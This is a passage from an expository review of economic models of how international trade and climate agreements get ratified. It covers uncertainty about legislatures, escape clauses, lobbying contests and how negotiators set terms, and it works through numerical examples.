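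Suppose the current legislature would accept a depth of up to 0.6, while the opposition would accept only 0.3. The president's party has a 60% chance of keeping control. An agreement at 0.3 is certain to pass, so it is worth 0.3. An agreement at 0.6 is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on average, so the president signs it, knowing that it will fail if the opposition wins. If the chance of keeping control fell below 50%, the president would sign at 0.3 instead.

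A more hostile opposition can make the president less willing to compromise. If the opposition would accept only 0.1, an agreement that both parties would accept is worth so little to the president that he or she would sign at 0.6 even with just a 20% chance of keeping control. In this example, greater differences between the parties therefore lead to more failed agreements.

### Why asking the ratifier may not help

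Kıbrıs explains why an executive's asking the legislature what it would accept may not work, even if the legislature stays the same. The model has a foreign executive, a domestic executive and a domestic ratifier, each of whom has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. Only the ratifier knows its own ideal. It can describe its preferences to the domestic executive, but the foreign executive hears this too. The two executives then bargain, and the ratifier approves or rejects the result.

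A ratifier has an incentive to sound harder to please than it is. Suppose its ideal depth is 0.4 and it would accept anything up to 0.8, which is as far from its ideal as the status quo is. If it admitted this, executives who wanted a deep agreement would sign at 0.8, and the ratifier would be no better off than under the status quo. If it claimed a limit of 0.4 and they believed it, they would sign at 0.4, its ideal. But the executives know that ratifiers have this incentive, so they discount the claim. Kıbrıs proves that, under certain assumptions, the executives learn nothing from the ratifier's claims.

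This weakens the case for using consultation to reduce uncertainty about the legislature. Consultation under fast-track rules may still help, because legislators can also share information they have no reason to distort, such as which local industries an agreement would affect. But their statements about what they would accept are the least reliable. A test vote is not always a better guide, as the Turkish vote on ports and airports showed.

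Kıbrıs also finds that a legislature more hawkish than its executive, meaning less willing to cooperate with the foreign country, prefers a risk-averse executive. This reverses a standard result in bargaining theory, where a risk-averse negotiator gets worse terms. The depth example shows one way this can happen. If the negotiator values depth by its square root, so that each addition counts for less than the one before, the best choice falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the chance of ratification rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A legislature with an ideal of 0.2 would reject the deeper agreement and keep the status quo, but it would accept the shallower one and be better off.

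### Escape clauses

Negotiators can respond to uncertainty by making an agreement shallower or by including an escape clause, which lets a country suspend some of its commitments without breaking the agreement. Almost all international trade agreements have one. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) explain why governments that cannot foresee future pressure at home would want such clauses, and why they should have to give something up to use them.

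In their model, two governments first agree on a penalty for using the escape clause, then set trade barriers repeatedly. In each period, a random shock determines how much pressure domestic firms put on each government. A government knows the pressure it faces now, but not what the other faces or what either will face later. It can comply, invoke the clause and pay the penalty, or break the agreement and end cooperation for good.

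Suppose a government would gain 2 from raising barriers in an ordinary year and 12 in a bad one, and it values future cooperation at 8. With a penalty of 4, it complies in ordinary years and uses the clause in bad ones, and the agreement survives. With a penalty of 1, it would use the clause every year, and the agreement would achieve little. With a penalty of 15, it would never use the clause, and it would abandon the agreement in the first bad year because the 12 it gained would exceed the 8 it lost.

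Rosendorff and Milner prove that an escape clause with a suitable penalty leaves both governments at least as well off as having no escape clause. They also argue that the clause makes an agreement easier to reach, because no government has to treat the initial terms as permanent. It could help with ratification for the same reason, since a legislator who fears a surge of imports gives up less by voting yes.

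Their evidence is suggestive, and they leave a systematic test to others. The United States, Canada, the European Union and Australia are the main users of escape clauses in world trade rules, and their leaders can lose office if they ignore a sudden rise in domestic pressure. Invoking a clause is not automatic. Of 92 cases under the main US safeguard law between 1975 and 1990, only 13 led to import relief. By contrast, the agreements from the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks had no escape clause of this kind.

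### Tests on trade agreements

In two papers, Leopoldo Biffi and Christian Winkler test how uncertainty affects trade agreements signed between 1990 and 2020. Both papers use the World Uncertainty Index, which counts how often the word "uncertain" and its variants appear in the Economist Intelligence Unit's reports on each country.

*When Win-Sets Turn Volatile*, the first paper and a conference draft, examines whether countries sign agreements at all. Biffi and Winkler argue that political and economic upheaval makes it harder for negotiators to judge what their country will accept, now and later. A country at the 10th percentile of uncertainty was 1.5 times as likely to sign an agreement in a given year as one at the 90th. The difference was larger in countries where more institutions could block a decision. At an average level of uncertainty, a country with few such institutions was 26%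 more likely to sign than one with many, and at very high levels it was three times as likely.

These results fit the idea that governments avoid agreements they may not get ratified, but the link is indirect. The index measures general uncertainty about a country, not uncertainty about what its legislature will accept, and upheaval could delay an agreement because ministers are busy with other things. The results also cover only signature, so they do not show how often signed agreements fail.

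The second paper, Biffi and Winkler's *Tightening or Loosening?*, examines the content of 251 bilateral agreements. Those signed after a sudden jump in uncertainty in at least one of the two countries scored about 0.8 to 1.1 points higher than the others on a seven-point index of depth, which covers tariff cuts and rules on matters such as investment, standards and competition. Biffi and Winkler found no robust increase in escape clauses and similar provisions. They attribute the greater depth to international firms, which worry about what governments will do in unsettled times and press for commitments that constrain them.

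The lack of an effect on escape clauses is weak evidence against Rosendorff and Milner's theory. Most trade agreements already have such clauses, so a sudden jump in uncertainty could add few more, and the theory concerns pressures that governments expect to vary for years. The finding on depth does not contradict the ratification models, because they make no general prediction about how uncertainty affects depth. In the depth example, a negotiator who knew that the limit was 0.5 would sign at 0.5. A negotiator who knew only that it was between 0.4 and 0.6 would sign at 0.4, and one who knew nothing about it would sign at 0.5 again.

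Governments can also change course during the process. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes a comparison of the European Union's trade deals with Japan, Canada and the South American bloc Mercosur. It found that the European Commission moved quickly when uncertainty was low, added measures to calm concerns when it was higher, and sometimes reopened negotiations when it was very high.

### The missing lobbies

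None of these models includes a lobby that decides how much to spend to change the ratifier's mind. The negotiators take the ratifier's preferences, known or unknown, as given. Rosendorff and Milner come closest because their model depends on political pressure from firms, but that pressure varies randomly and does not respond to the terms of the agreement.

The omission matters most for the formula 1 − d, which gives an agreement of depth 1/2 the same chance of ratification whether its opponents would lose a million dollars or a billion. If deeper terms lead opponents to spend more against the agreement, the chance of ratification falls faster than the formula implies, and negotiators should sign something shallower than 1/2. If deeper terms mainly bring in more money from supporters, negotiators can sign something deeper.

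## How negotiators set terms to reduce lobbying against ratification

Negotiators can weaken opposition to an agreement by choosing terms that harm opponents less. *Trade Agreements in the Shadow of Lobbying* (Buzard 2016) models this for tariffs. The executives of two countries agree on a single tariff for both. In each country, the industry that competes with imports then spends money lobbying the legislature to reject the agreement. If either legislature rejects it, the countries enter a trade war, in which the legislatures set higher tariffs after another round of lobbying.

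The legislature cares about consumers, tariff revenue and profits, but it multiplies the profits of the import-competing industry by a weight, γ. This weight rises as the industry spends more on lobbying, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Executives put a lower, fixed weight on these profits, so they want lower tariffs than the legislature does. Buzard has in mind the United States after the Second World War, when Congress was consistently more protectionist than the President.

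γ also has a random part, because nobody knows which legislator will cast the deciding vote. A lobby might win over a few key members who promise their colleagues' votes and then cannot deliver them. The lobby has to spend its money before it learns the result, whereas in *Protection for Sale* it could make payment conditional on the policy.

### Why executives keep tariffs higher than they want

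Without the random part, the lobby could calculate exactly how much it had to spend to block ratification, and it would spend that amount if blocking the agreement were worth more. The executives therefore choose the lowest tariff at which blocking it is not worth the expense. In Buzard's numerical example, the good would cost about 0.57 under free trade. The executives would prefer no tariff, and the legislatures would agree on 0.05 if nobody lobbied them. The executives set the tariff at 0.106, and the lobby spends nothing. If they set it at 0.105, the lobby would spend 0.0025 and the agreement would certainly fail.

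When ratification is uncertain, a higher tariff in the agreement makes failure less likely but usually does not rule it out. The legislature already prefers a higher tariff. The lobby also has less to gain from a trade war, so it spends less, and the legislature then gives the industry's profits less weight. The executives must weigh the lower risk of failure against having a tariff above the one they prefer if the agreement survives. They always accept at least a small increase, because it barely hurts them but noticeably reduces the chance of failure.

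The amount of uncertainty determines how far they go. The table shows Buzard's results for different ranges of the random part of γ.

| Random part of γ | Tariff signed | Lobbying against the agreement | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.106 | 0 | 0% |
| Up to 0.01 either way | 0.105 | 0 | 0% |
| Up to 0.06 either way | 0.099 | 0 | 0% |
| Up to 0.14 either way | 0.107 | 0 | 0% |
| Up to 0.25 either way | 0.078 | 0.0007 | 50.5% |

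In the first four rows, the executives raise the tariff just enough to keep the lobby out. In the last row, keeping it out would require too high a tariff, so they sign a deeper agreement and accept that it will fail about half the time. They still do better than with no agreement. The average tariff, allowing for failure, is 0.103, compared with 0.129 without one.

The US record under fast track, with no agreement voted down, looks more like the first four rows. But it understates how often signed agreements are at risk, because it leaves out those that Presidents held back.

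Buzard's model offers another explanation for why lobbying looks cheap. She cites an estimate that protection cost the US at least $8 billion a year in the mid-1980s, while lobbying on trade cost only about $200 million a year around 2000. In her model, an industry can receive protection without spending anything, because the executives have already raised the tariff to keep it from lobbying. She notes that about 15% of industries receive protection but apparently do not lobby. The explanation is hard to test, because an industry that the negotiators have satisfied looks much like one that never had the power to block anything.

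### An example with one lobby

A simpler model makes it easier to see when milder terms are worthwhile. Cole and colleagues use a contest success function, a formula that turns the efforts of opposing sides into each side's probability of winning. They count the government's own lean toward one side as if it were extra lobbying, and call this a head start. If the government leans toward ratifying with a head start of h, and opponents spend x, the probability of ratification is

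ρ = h / (h + x)

Opponents lose v_A if the agreement takes effect. They choose x to keep their expected loss plus their spending, v_A × ρ + x, as low as possible. An extra unit of spending reduces the expected loss by v_A × h / (h + x)², so they stop when this equals 1:

x = √(h × v_A) − h

If v_A is no larger than h, even the first unit is not worth spending, so they don't lobby. Otherwise, substituting x into the first formula gives ρ = √(h / v_A).

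Suppose the head start is 10. Opponents with 10 at stake spend nothing, and ratification is certain. Opponents with 40 at stake spend 10, and the chance of ratification falls to 1/2. Opponents with 90 at stake spend 20, and the chance falls to 1/3. Spending rises more slowly than the stake because each additional unit spent has less effect on the outcome.

Now suppose the negotiator chooses the depth d, and the agreement is worth d to them if it takes effect. The expected value of signing is d × ρ. The table shows this value when opponents' stakes start at 10 and rise at different rates.

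| Opponents' stakes rise with | Stakes at depths 1, 2 and 3 | Expected value at depths 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10, 20, 30 | 1.00, 1.41, 1.73 |
| The square of depth | 10, 40, 90 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| The cube of depth | 10, 80, 270 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.58 |

A negotiator benefits from milder terms only if the stakes rise faster than the square of the agreement's depth. If the stakes rise with the cube of depth, the negotiator signs at depth 1, the deepest agreement that opponents will not lobby against. If the stakes rise only in proportion to depth, the negotiator should sign the deepest agreement available, even though the chance of ratification falls with depth.

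This result depends on the head start, which the example holds at 10. If a deeper agreement brings larger national gains, the government may favor it more strongly. If the head start rose in proportion to depth, stakes would have to rise faster than the cube of depth for milder terms to be worthwhile. If deeper terms made the government less enthusiastic, a slower rise would be enough.

It also depends on the negotiator's benefit rising steadily with depth. Suppose instead that the benefit at depth d is 4d − d², which levels off to a peak of 4 at depth 2. Even if stakes rise only in proportion to depth, the negotiator does best at a depth of 4/3, where the expected value is about 3.1, compared with 2.8 at depth 2. Increasing depth from 4/3 to 2 adds little benefit but still provokes opposition.

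That is the main reason Buzard's executives always compromise. In her example, the industry's stake rises roughly in proportion to the tariff cut. Her formulas imply that cutting the tariff from 0.129 to 0.078 costs the industry about 0.009 in profits, and cutting it from 0.129 to zero costs about 0.022. The second cut is about 2.5 times as large as the first and costs about 2.4 times as much. Stakes might rise much faster under agreements where mild terms only reduce profits but demanding ones force firms to close.

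### Evidence from slower tariff cuts

Negotiators can ease an agreement's effects on particular industries without raising tariffs for all of them. US trade agreements often remove tariffs on sensitive products gradually, which gives the affected firms time to adjust. In *Courting the Median*, Thai (2026) examined the schedules for these cuts in 14 agreements, from NAFTA to the TPP. Industries in the districts of House members whose positions on trade were near the middle of the chamber received more of the slower cuts, and these concessions made their representatives more likely to support ratification.

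The effect disappeared when the district's representative had changed by the time of the vote. This fits Buzard's explanation less well, because if slower cuts work by reducing what local industry stands to lose, they should reduce the pressure on whoever represents the district. Thai's finding looks more like the result of a bargain with a particular legislator.

Thai's method assumes that being near the middle affects a member's vote only through these concessions. But a President who needs that vote might also offer other favors, which would likewise have no effect on a successor. The study still gives fairly good evidence that negotiators adjust terms with ratification in mind, but not that they do so to discourage lobbying.

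### Two simplifications in Buzard's model

Only opponents lobby in Buzard's main model, but Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues found that most firms that lobby on US trade agreements are large international companies that support them. This finding does not refute the model, because opponents in the model do not lobby when negotiators have softened the terms enough. Buzard notes that if exporters could lobby in the version without uncertainty, the executives could use their support to sign at lower tariffs, and opponents would still not lobby. She gives the US agreement with Panama as an example. Many lobbied for it, hardly anyone lobbied against it, and numerous industries received import protection.

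Leaving supporters out of the analysis matters more for the advice to negotiators, because milder terms also reduce what exporters stand to gain. A negotiator who softens an agreement to reduce lobbying against it may therefore lose some lobbying in its favor.

The other simplification is that the lobby ignores the chance that the partner country will fail to ratify. Buzard assumes that only one of the two legislatures gets the opportunity to reject the agreement, so a lobby never has to consider whether the other will reject it. Suppose instead that the partner has a 50% chance of ratifying, and that home opponents have 40 at stake with a head start of 10 against them. Blocking the agreement at home now saves them only 20 on average. In Cole and colleagues' model, the head start also halves, because the government expects only half the gain. Opponents then spend 5 instead of 10, and the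 home country's chance of ratifying stays at 50%. If the head start remained at 10, opponents would spend about 4 and the chance would rise to 71%.

Ignoring the partner country therefore overstates lobbying in both cases, but it understates the chance of ratification at home only in the second. Negotiators still have reason to set milder terms, though a negotiator who expects trouble with ratification abroad has less reason to make concessions to opponents at home.

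Buzard's main model also assumes that some outside authority enforces the agreement. A follow-up article, *Self-enforcing Trade Agreements and Lobbying*, considers countries that can punish a breach only by suspending cooperation. A longer suspension makes a government more reluctant to break the agreement. But import-competing firms benefit from high tariffs during the suspension, so a longer one also gives them more reason to lobby for a breach. The best suspension is therefore neither very short nor very long.

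### Agreements that protect governments from lobbies

Lobbying can also make a government want an agreement. *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare, 1998) starts from the common argument that a government can use a trade agreement to distance itself from groups seeking protection. This is puzzling at first, because a government that sells protection can demand enough in contributions to make up for the harm, so it should have no wish to stop.

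One argument for committing to free trade is that investors act before the government and the lobby negotiate. If investors expect a tariff on steel, they build too many steel mills. The mills already exist when the lobby offers contributions, so nobody compensates the government for that waste. Suppose that, once the mills exist, contributions leave the government 2 better off than free trade would, but the misplaced investment leaves it 5 worse off. The government would then gain 3 by committing to free trade before anyone builds.

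The 1998 model covers one small country that chooses between free trade and no commitment. *A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare, 2005) extends it to two large countries that can agree on any tariff, and lets lobbies influence the agreement itself. In the extended model, governments that care more about contributions make larger tariff cuts, because without an agreement they would give more protection, which would attract more wasted investment. The cuts are also deeper where capital can move easily between industries. If all capital can move, the best agreement is free trade, even when lobbies influence the terms. Owners have little reason to pay for lasting protection when new investment would soon compete away the extra profits.

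Buzard reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because in her model the threat of lobbying makes agreements shallower. The conclusions differ mostly because the lobby can act at different times in the two models. Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare assume that a concluded agreement binds the government, while in Buzard's model a lobby can still persuade the legislature to reject it. A government may therefore want a deep agreement to escape future lobbying but have to make it shallower to get it ratified.

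Maggi (2019) adds, in *Anti-lobbying gains from international agreements*, that lobbying itself uses up resources, such as lobbyists' time, offices and travel, that could have produced something else. If an agreement fixes a policy exactly, nobody has a reason to spend money trying to change it afterward. A country could remove the reason for domestic lobbying through its own laws or constitution. But when foreign firms lobby its government, the foreign country loses those resources, so the government has no reason to prevent the lobbying without an agreement.

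Foreign interests spent at least $534.7 million to influence US policy in 2017, according to a figure Maggi cites. After President Trump announced steel and aluminum tariffs in 2018, foreign governments and firms rushed to seek exemptions, and South Korea, Brazil, Argentina and Mexico were among those that obtained them. A rule against treating countries differently would discourage such lobbying, because each exporter would have to lobby for a tariff cut that its foreign rivals would share. But foreign lobbying can push tariffs down toward the level that would be best for both countries, so stopping it may do harm as well as good.

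The two theories differ on tariff ceilings, which most trade agreements use instead of exact tariffs. Under a ceiling, the government can threaten to set a lower tariff, so the industry has to keep paying for protection. Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare see this as an advantage because the payments discourage overinvestment in the industry, while Maggi sees the continued lobbying as a waste. Which effect matters more depends on how much of the spending reaches politicians as contributions. Maggi notes that US lobbying expenditures are roughly ten times the contributions from political action committees, which favors exact commitments. He also accepts that lobbying is not entirely wasteful when it gives politicians useful information.

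Another drawback of lasting commitments is that they can increase lobbying against ratification, even if they end years of future lobbying. In the example above, opponents who would lose 10 a year would not fight a one-year agreement. If the agreement lasted four years, they would have 40 at stake, and the chance of ratification would fall to 1/2. This assumes that the head start stays at 10, as it might if politicians valued only the gains before the next election.

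### Treaties designed with the next election in view

In the work discussed so far, negotiators want their agreements to take effect. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) explains why an incumbent might prefer to leave the outcome uncertain. In its model, which has no lobbies, a government signs an environmental treaty that requires it to cut pollution or face a sanction, and the winner of the next election decides whether to comply.

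Suppose the burden of complying is 4 for the green party, 6 for the typical voter and 8 for the brown party. Both parties would comply if the sanction were 9, and neither would if it were 3, so in both cases the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer one party. If the sanction were 5 or 7, only the green party would comply. At 7, the voter would rather comply than bear the sanction, so the treaty helps the green party. At 5, the voter would rather bear the sanction and so prefers the brown party.

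Each party can therefore design a treaty that helps it win elections, as long as its opponent would handle the treaty differently. Battaglini and Harstad call such a treaty weak, because compliance depends on who wins. They prove that incumbents who care enough about staying in office always sign weak treaties, even when no treaty would be better. Incumbents who do not care about reelection never gain from one. Weak treaties also tend to set larger pollution cuts, partly to offset the risk that the next government will not deliver them in full.

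Battaglini and Harstad apply this to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. US negotiators had been aiming to return emissions to their 1990 level. When Vice President Gore took charge, they accepted a target 7% below that level, although the Senate was likely to object. An official who took part later told researchers that Gore expected climate policy to win votes in the 2000 presidential election. Gore lost, and the Bush administration abandoned plans to ratify. In Australia, a conservative government signed the protocol but did not ratify it. Labor ratified it after winning power in 2007.

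The Australian case shows that ratification can depend on an election, but the parties' different views on climate policy could explain that even if negotiators did not design the treaty strategically. The account of Gore's motives is more direct evidence of strategy, though it comes from interviews held after the agreement had failed in the United States. If it is accurate, softer terms might have improved the chance of ratification but given Gore less to campaign on.

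## Supporters and opponents lobbying in two countries at once

In Buzard's model only opponents lobby, but lobbies worked both for and against the TPP. According to Cole and colleagues, US pork, chicken and corn producers, Nike and Walmart lobbied for it, while carmakers, labor unions and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, lobbied against it. Their model has supporters and opponents lobbying in both countries. They call this a parallel contest because each country has its own lobbying contest, but the agreement needs ratification in both.

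### From spending to a chance of ratification

As outlined earlier, the governments in the model first announce tariffs, then the lobbies contribute to their own governments, and finally each government decides whether to ratify. All the lobbies choose their contributions at the same time, and losing lobbies do not get their contributions back.

The simplest contest success function, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, works like a lottery in which each dollar buys one ticket. If supporters spend $8 and opponents spend $4, supporters hold two thirds of the tickets, so the country ratifies with probability 2/3.

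In this lottery, a head start is a number of free tickets. Write x_P for the supporters' spending, x_A for the opponents' spending and h for a head start in favor of ratification. The probability that the home country ratifies is

ρ = (x_P + h) / (x_P + h + x_A)

The head start depends on how much the government expects to gain by ratifying:

h = b × ρ* × aΔW

As before, ΔW is the change in national welfare and a is the government's weight on it. The government multiplies the gain by ρ* because it comes only if the foreign country ratifies too. The number b converts a dollar of the government's expected gain into dollars of lobbying. If the agreement would lower welfare, the opponents get the head start instead, and the formula adds it to x_A.

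Cole and colleagues justify this formula in an appendix, where the government adds a random shock, such as media coverage of trade, to the logarithm of x_P + h and another to the logarithm of x_A, then compares the two results. This is the additive-shock model again, except that the ratio of the two totals matters rather than the difference. But the government already has the money when it decides, so it has no obvious reason to reward whoever paid more. Cole and colleagues assume that repeated dealings between governments and lobbies, which they do not model, provide the reason.

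Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, reports the complaint that economists add head starts to contest formulas ad hoc, and responds by deriving them from more basic principles. Each contestant's effort reduces the others' chances. The main principle is that the relative strength of any two contestants' effects should stay the same if everyone multiplies their effort by the same factor. This principle allows a head start, even though the odds change. If supporters have a head start of 4 and each side spends 8, supporters have 12 of 20 tickets, or 60%. If both sides double their spending, supporters have 20 of 36, or 56%. However, Yu's proof requires at least three contestants, so it does not strictly cover a country with two lobbies.

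### How much each side spends

Supporters gain v_P if both countries ratify, and they pay x_P whatever happens. Opponents lose v_A if both countries ratify, and they pay x_A whatever happens. Measured against the status quo, their expected payoffs are

Supporters: ρ × ρ* × v_P − x_P

Opponents: −ρ × ρ* × v_A − x_A

Each lobby spends until another dollar would improve its prospects by exactly a dollar. For any given spending by the other side, its best response is

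x_P = √(ρ* × v_P × x_A) − x_A − h

x_A = √(ρ* × v_A × (x_P + h)) − (x_P + h)

A lobby spends nothing if its expression is negative. If ρ* × v_A is 24 and there is no head start, opponents' spending rises and then falls as supporters spend more. Opponents spend about 5 when supporters spend 2, and 6 when supporters spend 6. They spend only about 4 when supporters spend 15, because another dollar would then barely change the odds.

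In equilibrium, both equations hold at once. Rearranging them shows that each square root equals x_P + h + x_A, so the two square roots equal each other:

v_P × x_A = v_A × (x_P + h)

The supporters' total, including the head start, is therefore to the opponents' spending as v_P is to v_A. Putting this into the contest success function gives

ρ = v_P / (v_P + v_A)

To find total lobbying, square both sides of x_P + h + x_A = √(ρ* × v_A × (x_P + h)) and divide by x_P + h + x_A. The right-hand side becomes ρ* × ρ × v_A, and subtracting the head start leaves

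x_P + x_A = ρ* × ρ × v_A − h

When both lobbies spend, ρ depends only on the ratio of their stakes. The foreign country's chance of ratifying and the head start affect how much the lobbies spend, but neither appears in the formula for ρ.

The exact value of ρ depends on how much randomness affects the outcome. A more general formula raises each side's total to a power r, which is smaller when random shocks are larger. If supporters have 60 at stake and opponents 40, the chance of ratification is 60% when r = 1, the value that Cole and colleagues use, compared with 55% when r = 1/2 and 65% when r = 3/2. More randomness moves the probability closer to 50%, but the side with more at stake still has the advantage.

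### An example with stakes of 60 and 40

Suppose that in each country supporters have 60 at stake, opponents have 40, and neither side has a head start. Each country then ratifies with probability 60/100 = 0.6, and the adoption probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Total lobbying in each country is 0.6 × 0.6 × 40 = 14.4, of which supporters spend 8.64 and opponents 5.76.

Under the acceptance rule from *Protection for Sale*, this agreement would certainly pass, because supporters could outbid opponents in both countries. In the contest, opponents spend money even though they will probably lose at home. If they spent nothing, the home country would certainly ratify, and their expected loss would be 0.6 × 40 = 24. By spending 5.76, they reduce the expected loss from the agreement to 14.4, so their total expected cost is 20.16.

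Suppose that opponents in the foreign country have 240 at stake instead of 40. The foreign country's chance of ratifying falls to 60/300 = 0.2. Home lobbying falls by two thirds, to 4.8, with supporters spending 2.88 and opponents 1.92. The home country's chance of ratifying stays at 0.6, because both home lobbies discount their stakes by the same factor, but the adoption probability falls to 0.12. Foreign lobbying doubles to 28.8.

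A lack of lobbying in one country is weak evidence that the agreement has few opponents there. Opposing lobbies may be saving their money because they expect the other country to reject the agreement.

The home country's odds of ratifying stay the same only if both sides agree about the foreign country's chances. If home supporters thought the foreign country had a 60% chance of ratifying and home opponents thought 20%, the two sides would act as if they had 36 and 8 at stake, and the home country's chance of ratifying would be 36/44, or 82%.

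### Why a modest head start makes no difference

In this model, the home government's existing support for an agreement does not make ratification more likely unless that support is strong. Suppose the government's lean, measured by baΔW, is 10. If the foreign country's chance of ratifying is 0.6, supporters get a head start of 6. They needed a total of 8.64 before, so they now spend only 2.64 and the head start supplies the rest. Opponents face the same total as before and still spend 5.76, so the chance of ratification remains 0.6.

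*Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2018) describes head starts as perfect substitutes for a contestant's own effort. In the example, the government collects 6 less in contributions, and ratification becomes no more likely. A government that wanted contributions would do better to hide its support for the agreement, if it could.

This result depends on the form of the contest. *Offsetting Distortion Effects of Head Starts on Incentives in Tullock Contests* (Knyazev and Moser, 2024) examines a formula in which each side's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' totals rather than their ratio. In its numerical example, two otherwise identical contestants make the same effort even though one has a head start. The formula implies that the favored contestant wins about 63% of the time, instead of the half it would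 win without the head start.

Even with the ratio formula, the head start would help somewhat if each extra dollar were harder to raise than the one before. As the favored lobby cut its spending, its last dollars would become easier to raise, so it would not cut by the full head start. Whether a government's mild support improves the odds therefore depends on details of lobbying that are hard to observe, and I would not rely on the claim that it has no effect.

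### When the government's support is strong

Cole and colleagues assume that head starts are small enough for both lobbies to keep spending. The following case, which is not in their article, extends their model to a government that favors the agreement so strongly that supporters stop spending.

Supporters stop once the head start is at least as large as what they would otherwise have spent. Their spending without a head start is ρ* × ρ² × v_A, and the head start is ρ* × baΔW, so they stop when

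baΔW ≥ ρ² × v_A, with ρ = v_P / (v_P + v_A)

In the example, the limit is 0.36 × 40 = 14.4. Beyond it, supporters cannot cut their spending any further, so extra support from the government finally improves the odds. Only opponents are then paying, as in the earlier example with one lobby, where the chance of ratification was √(h / v_A). Here the opponents' stake counts as ρ* × v_A and the head start is b × ρ* × aΔW, so the foreign country's chance cancels out:

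ρ = √(baΔW / v_A)

With v_A = 40 and baΔW = 30, ρ is √0.75, or about 0.87. If both countries were in this position, the adoption probability would be 0.75, compared with 0.36 without head starts. Once baΔW reaches v_A, opponents give up too, and ratification is certain.

The table shows how the home contest changes as the government's support grows, with the foreign country's chance of ratifying held at 0.6.

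| Government's lean, baΔW | Head start | Supporters spend | Opponents spend | Chance that home ratifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.64 | 5.76 | 60% |
| 10 | 6 | 2.64 | 5.76 | 60% |
| 14.4 | 8.64 | 0 | 5.76 | 60% |
| 30 | 18 | 0 | 2.78 | 87% |
| 40 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Two related results support this extension. Cole and colleagues obtain a similar square root for a government that raises its own tariff without an agreement, since only one lobby pays in that case. Franke and colleagues prove that a lottery contest of this kind has exactly one equilibrium, whichever contestants have dropped out. Their general formula reduces to this one when only one contestant is active.

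A government can sometimes collect more money by leaning strongly toward one side. Suppose that the foreign country is certain to ratify, and that home supporters have 10 at stake and opponents have 90. Without a head start, the two lobbies spend a total of 9, and the chance of ratification is 10%. If the supporters get a head start of 22.5, they spend nothing, the opponents spend 22.5, and the chance rises to 50%. Franke and colleagues show that no other head start would bring in more. With two lobbies, a head start can increase the total only if one lobby has at least three times as much at stake as the other.

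Which case applies depends heavily on b, which Cole and colleagues do not estimate. In the earlier example, the agreement raised national welfare by 10 and a was 2, so baΔW is 20 if b is 1. With stakes of 60 and 40, supporters would then have stopped paying. If a were about 60, as the estimates from US trade barriers suggest, supporters would stop once b exceeded 0.024 and opponents at about 0.067. Cole and colleagues' assumption that both sides keep spending is therefore easy to satisfy if governments care little about national welfare, but it requires a much smaller b if they care as much as those estimates imply.

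### Why governments may cut tariffs further than standard theory predicts

When governments choose the terms in the first stage, they can foresee how the lobbies will respond. In the standard economic theory of trade agreements, a large country's tariff lowers the price that foreign exporters receive. Foreigners bear part of the cost, so each country sets its tariff too high. In this theory, the only purpose of an agreement is to remove this incentive to shift costs abroad, which it does by letting the countries cut tariffs together.

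In the parallel contest, a government also collects contributions from both sides, whether or not the agreement survives. Adding total lobbying to the expected welfare gain gives its expected benefit from signing:

ρ × ρ* × (v_A + aΔW) − h

Lobbies' contributions give a government a reason to choose deeper terms, because lobbies with more at stake pay more. Exporters are especially important because an agreement gives them a reason to lobby at home. They otherwise have no reason to lobby over their own country's tariff, which does not affect their sales abroad, but under an agreement they get lower foreign tariffs only if their own country ratifies.

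Each government also cares about the partner's chance of ratifying. If that chance rises, lobbies at home spend more, and the welfare gain becomes more likely. Deeper terms give the partner's exporters more to gain and its import-competing firms more to lose, so its chance of ratifying rises only if the exporters' stakes grow proportionally faster. Cole and colleagues call this condition pro-trade biased polarization, and they use it to prove that governments cut tariffs further than standard theory predicts.

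The table illustrates the condition with two identical countries and no head starts. The deep agreement is slightly worse for national welfare than the moderate one.

| Agreement | Supporters' and opponents' stakes | aΔW | Adoption probability | Contributions to each government | Expected welfare benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40 and 40 | 20 | 25% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
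| Deep, supporters' stakes grow faster | 100 and 50 | 16 | 44% | 22.2 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| Deep, opponents' stakes grow faster | 50 and 100 | 16 | 11% | 11.1 | 1.8 | 12.9 |

If supporters' stakes grow faster than opponents' as the agreement deepens, each government does better with the deep agreement, because it brings in more money and is more likely to take effect. If opponents' stakes grow faster, the governments prefer the moderate agreement, because the deep one's lower chance of adoption outweighs the slightly larger payments the lobbies would make over it.

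Exporters' stakes are likely to grow faster because exporters expand as their price rises, so each further increase applies to more goods, while import-competing firms shrink as their price falls, so each further cut applies to fewer. Suppose a firm's output equals its price, which makes its profit half the square of the price, and both kinds of firm start at a price of 10. If the agreement moves each price by 1, exporters gain 10.5 and import-competing firms lose 9.5. If it moves each price by 2, exporters gain 22 and import-competing firms lose 18, and the chance of ratification rises from 52.5% to 55%. Cole and colleagues report that this pattern holds, at least weakly, in several common trade models, including ones with imperfect competition.

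In their 2018 version, governments favor protection even without lobbying, but if lobbying has enough influence over ratification, governments sign the most liberal agreement that their negotiating rules permit. This is another possible explanation for why lobbying looks cheap. If lobbying over agreements lowers tariffs, a government can have low tariffs even when lobbies influence it strongly.

### A climate agreement where opponents' stakes grow faster

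Cole and colleagues also apply the model to two countries that agree to cut emissions. Each ton emitted adds the same amount of harm and affects both countries equally, while each further cut costs the polluting country more than the one before. Opponents' stakes therefore grow faster than supporters' stakes as the agreed cuts deepen, which is the reverse of the condition for trade.

Each country's cut is measured from the level it would emit if it ignored the damage entirely. The units are scaled so that a cut of 1 is best for a country that counts only the damage to itself, and the best cut for the two countries together is 2. In Cole and colleagues' example, which has no head starts and sets a to 2, lobbying leads each country to cut by 1.46 without an agreement. The agreement the governments sign requires a cut of 3.32.

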